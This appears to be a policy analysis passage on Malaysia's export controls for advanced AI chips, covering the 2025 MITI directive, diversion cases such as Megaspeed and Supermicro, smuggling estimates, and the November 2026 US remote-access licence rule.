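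Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter compares the product with the annex, then emails a form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before shipment. On the form, the exporter gives the chip model, the quantity, the end user, the intended use and the final destination. The secretariat replies by email to say whether the exporter needs a permit. Neither the directive nor the guideline sets a deadline for that reply.

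An exporter who needs a permit must submit the manufacturer's classification of the product and a re-export licence from the country of origin. For a GPU going to China, that means a US licence, which BIS would refuse by default. Malaysia can therefore stop the shipment under its own law without judging whether it breaks US law.

Failing to give the notice that section 12 requires is a crime. The maximum penalties depend on intent:

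| | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| With intent or knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | fine of RM20 million |
| Without intent or knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | fine of RM10 million |

The largest fine, RM20 million (about $4.7 million), is just over 1% of the value of the servers in the original Singapore case, so prison is the more serious threat for a dealer moving hardware on that scale.

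### Which shipments need a permit

MITI announced the control in broader terms than the directive uses. *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI's press statement of 14 July, required a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of such chips with immediate effect. The directive requires exporters to notify only when they know or suspect a restricted activity. This may not cover chips used to train a commercial chatbot in Shanghai, for example, because that use is not obviously connected with weapons of mass destruction.

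The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading of the text, an exporter with no knowledge or suspicion of such a use need not notify anyone. It left open whether MITI would require notice in every case anyway. Baker McKenzie was unsure how closely MITI would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. Both firms noted that the directive applies to chips from any country, although the press statement mentions only those of US origin.

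MITI's guideline requires an exporter to submit the form whenever a product meets the technical specifications or the exporter cannot tell whether it does. The guideline does not limit this requirement to shipments suspected of involving a restricted activity, but Rahmat Lim advised its readers to file only if the shipment might involve one.

A cautious company will probably follow the guideline by filing the form and waiting. But a guideline cannot widen the offence in the Act, which matters in a prosecution. A defendant who had sold GPUs to a Chinese internet company without giving notice could argue that nothing suggested a link to weapons, and the directive's wording would support that argument.

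On the narrow reading, however, the directive added little beyond naming the chips and warning the trade about them, because Section 12 already applied to any unlisted item that an exporter suspected was destined for a weapons programme. MITI plainly intended the directive to do more. In November 2026 it was still telling companies that they must obtain a permit before exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance US AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

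Putting the chips on the Strategic Items List would remove the doubt, because listed goods need a permit whatever the exporter knows. In July 2025, MITI described the directive as a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to list the chips. It had apparently not listed them a year later, as Malaysia's July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, still describes them as unlisted strategic goods. The notification also classes the control as non-automatic licensing, meaning that officials may refuse an application. DNH, another Malaysian law firm, describes the directive as part of a wider reform that includes amendments to the Act proposed in 2026.

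MITI's statements on the control do not include the number of permits sought, granted or refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether exporters comply or whether the secretariat has ever stopped a shipment.

### Imports, rented computing power and customers

The directive applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. Importing them still required no permit in November 2026. MITI gave the example of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, which had brought its own servers and chips into data centres where it was a tenant. The ministry had visited those data centres as part of routine monitoring, but said the visits were not an endorsement of the company.

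This leaves officials without a reliable starting point for tracing hardware. If they do not know who imported a server, they have no reason to notice when it disappears. Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged the problem in parliament on 1 December 2026, 20 months after Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment. He asked how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He had asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

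The directive also does not cover remote access, so the engineers who carried the hard drives could repeat their trip today without filling in MITI's form. It does not require data centres to disclose their customers, and the form requires an end user to be named only when hardware is about to be moved.

The directive's timing also limits its use. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia peaked in April 2025, three months before it took effect. A dealer who sent GPUs on to China that spring did not need to follow the new procedure, and MITI would have to rely on older law, such as the ban on false customs declarations in the Customs Act 1967. In November 2026, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of whether companies re-exported chips brought into or through Malaysia and whether they complied with local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal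 re-exports, says deputy minister*). Because of the directive's timing, officials could find that chips went to China and still find little to prosecute in Malaysia.

### Malaysia's reasons and the October trade agreement

Malaysia had a commercial motive for requiring permits. MITI's July statement warned companies to respect the international obligations that applied to them so as to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties on firms that deal with a sanctioned party. The permit requirement also gave Washington less reason to impose the drafted restrictions, which could have cut Johor's data centres off from the GPUs they were built for.

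Leaving imports and rentals out of the permit requirement also protected Malaysia's data centre business. Chinese companies are important customers of the data centres, and a requirement to name them could have driven some elsewhere. On the day of Johari's statement to parliament, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised to enforce export laws, citing semiconductor trade with the United States worth RM233 billion, but refused to accept conditions that would keep Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia.

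Lawful exporters, including the server plants in Johor, must also complete the paperwork. The directive applies inside free industrial and commercial zones, where factories otherwise face lighter customs rules. Companies with an approved internal compliance programme may apply for permits covering several shipments, but MITI decides case by case. Stephen Innes, a market analyst quoted by the state news agency Bernama, expected multinationals to manage but smaller firms without good legal support to have more trouble. Malaysia's electronics exports to the United States kept growing quickly through December 2025, so the new procedure evidently did not severely restrict lawful trade.

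On 26 October 2025 Malaysia went further by signing the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in Kuala Lumpur. It agreed to cooperate in regulating trade in sensitive technology, to align with unilateral US export controls and to ensure that its companies did not undermine them. It also agreed to work towards restricting its nationals' dealings with companies on US blacklists. The agreement would take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures.

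Read literally, the promise to align would commit Malaysia to far more than Directive No. 1/2025, because US controls depend on the destination and the buyer's headquarters, not on a suspected link to weapons. But in November 2026, MITI said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies operating there to take them into account.

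## Seizures, traced servers and the US licence rule, 2026

Malaysian customs officers twice seized AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in 2026. On 5 June they found 72 server units worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found another 30, worth about $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

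Both shipments were in the airport's free trade zone, awaiting re-export to another Asian country under false customs descriptions. Customs officials said the re-exports needed a permit, which Malaysia has required since July 2025. They believe one syndicate was behind the two shipments and at least three other attempts. In each case, officials called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment. They did not name the countries of origin or destination, so the servers may not have come from Taiwan. China is the most likely destination, but this is unconfirmed.

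The two seizures totalled about $25 million, roughly 1% of the value of the computer hardware that Taiwan was sending to Malaysia each month in spring 2026. That share is a poor measure of the volume of smuggling, because seizures depend on where officers look.

Some of the hardware that passed through Malaysia did not come from Taiwan. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping chips worth tens of millions of dollars from California to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

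### The Gigabyte system in Shanghai

The clearest public case of a server going from a Taiwanese maker to a Malaysian buyer and then to China involves a single system. In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, in a Shanghai data centre. *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Free Malaysia Today's version of the story, ties the site to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that Singapore police were also investigating.

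One system held 72 Blackwell chips and came from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. On 30 November Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It required customers to promise in writing not to divert servers. It believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments.

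Gigabyte's statement establishes the sale. The evidence that the system reached Shanghai comes from Chinese documents that Bloomberg reviewed, which list the serial numbers. If the system left from Malaysia, it left after the permit requirement began. An exporter would have needed a US licence to get a Malaysian permit, so the most likely explanation is that nobody applied for one.

At Megaspeed's average price per GPU, the system would be worth about $2.4 million. The site may hold much more hardware. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Huang used up to $270 million of AI computing equipment to raise finance, much of it listed at the same data centre. The records do not establish that this equipment came through Malaysia.

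### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is the largest case with a known Malaysian connection. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia counted Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the sites it checked. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, worth about $1.7 billion at the company's average price.

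A gap between imports and an inventory does not prove smuggling, since some GPUs could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not check, and Megaspeed had an Indonesian subsidiary that also imported Nvidia hardware. Still, more than a third of the purchases would be a lot of expensive equipment to leave unused. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said Huang left the company in August 2025.

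Internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the value of the company's known imports. However, the contracted hardware was not necessarily delivered, and the same hardware may appear in more than one contract. Free Malaysia Today's *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026) reports that some of the largest transactions involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

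US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, according to a joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the joint statement of 16 November 2026 announced no charges. Shipping records seen by Reuters show that the group's Indonesian subsidiary was importing Nvidia hardware as late as 2026, despite the ban.

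The Malaysian government changed its account within days. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's local arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request, Teoh reports. Three days later MITI said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported the chips that Speedmatrix brought in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication of re-exports. MITI had not announced a result by 6 December.

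### The Supermicro indictment

In the largest smuggling case by value, US federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, in March 2026. Prosecutors charged him and two others with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. The prosecutors allege that an unnamed Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as the end user. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes the alleged route from assembly in the United States, through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, to the Southeast Asian company, and then to China through a logistics firm.

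Prosecutors allege that servers worth about half a billion dollars went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no value for shipments outside that period. The indictment, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

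The buyer could have been in any of several countries, so none of the $2.5 billion can be counted as Malaysian trade, even though the three weeks overlap with the peak in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. The buyer does not seem to have been Megaspeed, because Epoch AI notes that reporting names different suppliers for that company, namely Nvidia itself and a server maker called Aivres.

### How much hardware reached China

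Two research groups have tried to measure the wider trade. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia GPUs. It identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were together worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-GPU server.

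C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The June airport seizure supports this, as it was worth nearly as much as all 50 shipments combined. Trade data mostly reveals smuggling in which the goods are described accurately. The $13.4 million is a total for three countries, so it doesn't show Malaysia's share.

Epoch AI estimated how much computing power was smuggled to China through 2025, including undetected smuggling. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster Blackwell GPU counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

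Epoch AI reached this figure by making two estimates and blending them:

- **Diversion.** Researchers added up the GPUs in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- **Resale.** They multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume each one sold, then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000.

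A computer repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of totals. The most important input is the share of diversion that investigators and journalists have caught. Epoch AI's median guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two estimates roughly agree, which makes them more persuasive, but both draw on some of the same press reports.

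The routes of smuggled chips on sale in China are rarely known, so the resale estimate cannot be broken down by transit country. More is known about the routes in the diversion cases, but two of those cases account for most of the total.

| Case | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Known connection to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro indictment | about 80,000 | about 141,000 | None; buyer unnamed |
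| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 | Data centres in Malaysia |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | Servers sent there from Singapore |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 | Servers sent there from Singapore |
| Total, with eight smaller cases | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

If all of Megaspeed's uncounted GPUs and all the servers in the two Singapore cases went to China through Malaysia, Malaysia's share of the alleged total would be about 45%. If the uncounted GPUs have an innocent explanation, the Singapore cases would make up less than a tenth. The Supermicro servers, half of the total, cannot be assigned to any country. Even if Malaysia's share of these allegations were known, it would not be its share of all smuggling, because police and reporters have investigated some routes more closely than others.

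Epoch AI's estimate also excludes GPUs that stayed in Malaysia while Chinese customers used them remotely, which US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

### The November 2026 licence rule

Washington closed much of that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

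The first main change is that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

The second change requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed that Malaysia's directive also uses. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with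 eight GPUs each. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in 2025 rented about 300 servers, so a similar deal would probably exceed the threshold.

For a buyer in Malaysia, the two changes work out as follows:

| Buyer or use | Licence before the rule | Licence since the rule |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, no large Chinese customers | No | No, but the exporter must report |
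| Malaysian or Singaporean operator, no large Chinese customers | No | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |
| Any operator renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Generally no | Yes, decided case by case |

BIS adds together data centres that work as one network, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. They also need a licence to rent a Chinese customer chips that they imported for another purpose. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

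The remote-access control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what users see on social media, and this exemption could matter a great deal in Johor. ByteDance could therefore have a case for running TikTok's recommendations on Malaysian GPUs, but not for training a chatbot on them. An operator may find it hard to check which of the two a customer is doing.

The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced it would. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept that rule's exception for manufacturing, which could help server plants in Johor continue to import GPUs for assembly. The firm thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal could be challenged. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

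### The blacklisting and Malaysia's response

BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip controls. A few days later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed itself to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. It also added six other companies. Suppliers now need a licence to sell all seven anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

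The official notice lists three of the seven companies under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. The last may be Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, since "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, is also on the list. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, and did not state that any had diverted chips.

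Malaysia cooperated with much of this. Johari said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the new rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also sought clarification from Washington before notifying the country's 117 approved data-centre projects. After the blacklisting, the government ordered those projects not to host the seven companies or do business with them, according to The News International. The order was a considerable step for a government that said it did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

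The list of chip importers that Johari requested from Washington would contain only the buyers that suppliers knew about. Prosecutors in the Singapore and Supermicro cases allege that the declared buyers lied, so officials would still have to inspect the servers.

On 1 December Anwar told parliament that Malaysia could accept a US condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He rejected similar limits on companies from other countries. His answer concerned chips made in Malaysia, but the November rule mainly covers foreign-made GPUs in Malaysian data centres, so he left open how far he would restrict Chinese tenants.

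On 6 December Anwar called the US restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control. He asked Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to assess the impact, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Malaysia was still negotiating with Washington and seeking a common position with Singapore and other Southeast Asian governments, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

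### Data-centre finance

Lenders had reacted before the rule came out. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by 13 November, and that they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. Data centres had accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of approved investment nationwide in the first half of 2026, so a long delay would hurt the economy well beyond Johor. Shares in YTL Power, whose data-centre business is an Nvidia cloud partner, fell by an eighth that week as investors tried to work out the company's exposure to Megaspeed.

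DayOne, which operates two large buildings in Johor, told lenders in late November that it was ending its contract to lease 18 MW to Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At the density Epoch AI estimated for DayOne's buildings, 18 MW would power about 12,000 H100s, a small part of the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia counted.

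New tenants may have trouble filling such space with GPUs. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Liew, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI server shipments to Malaysia*). If the report is right, the halt goes further than the rule, which still allows shipments to American companies and to anyone else with a licence.
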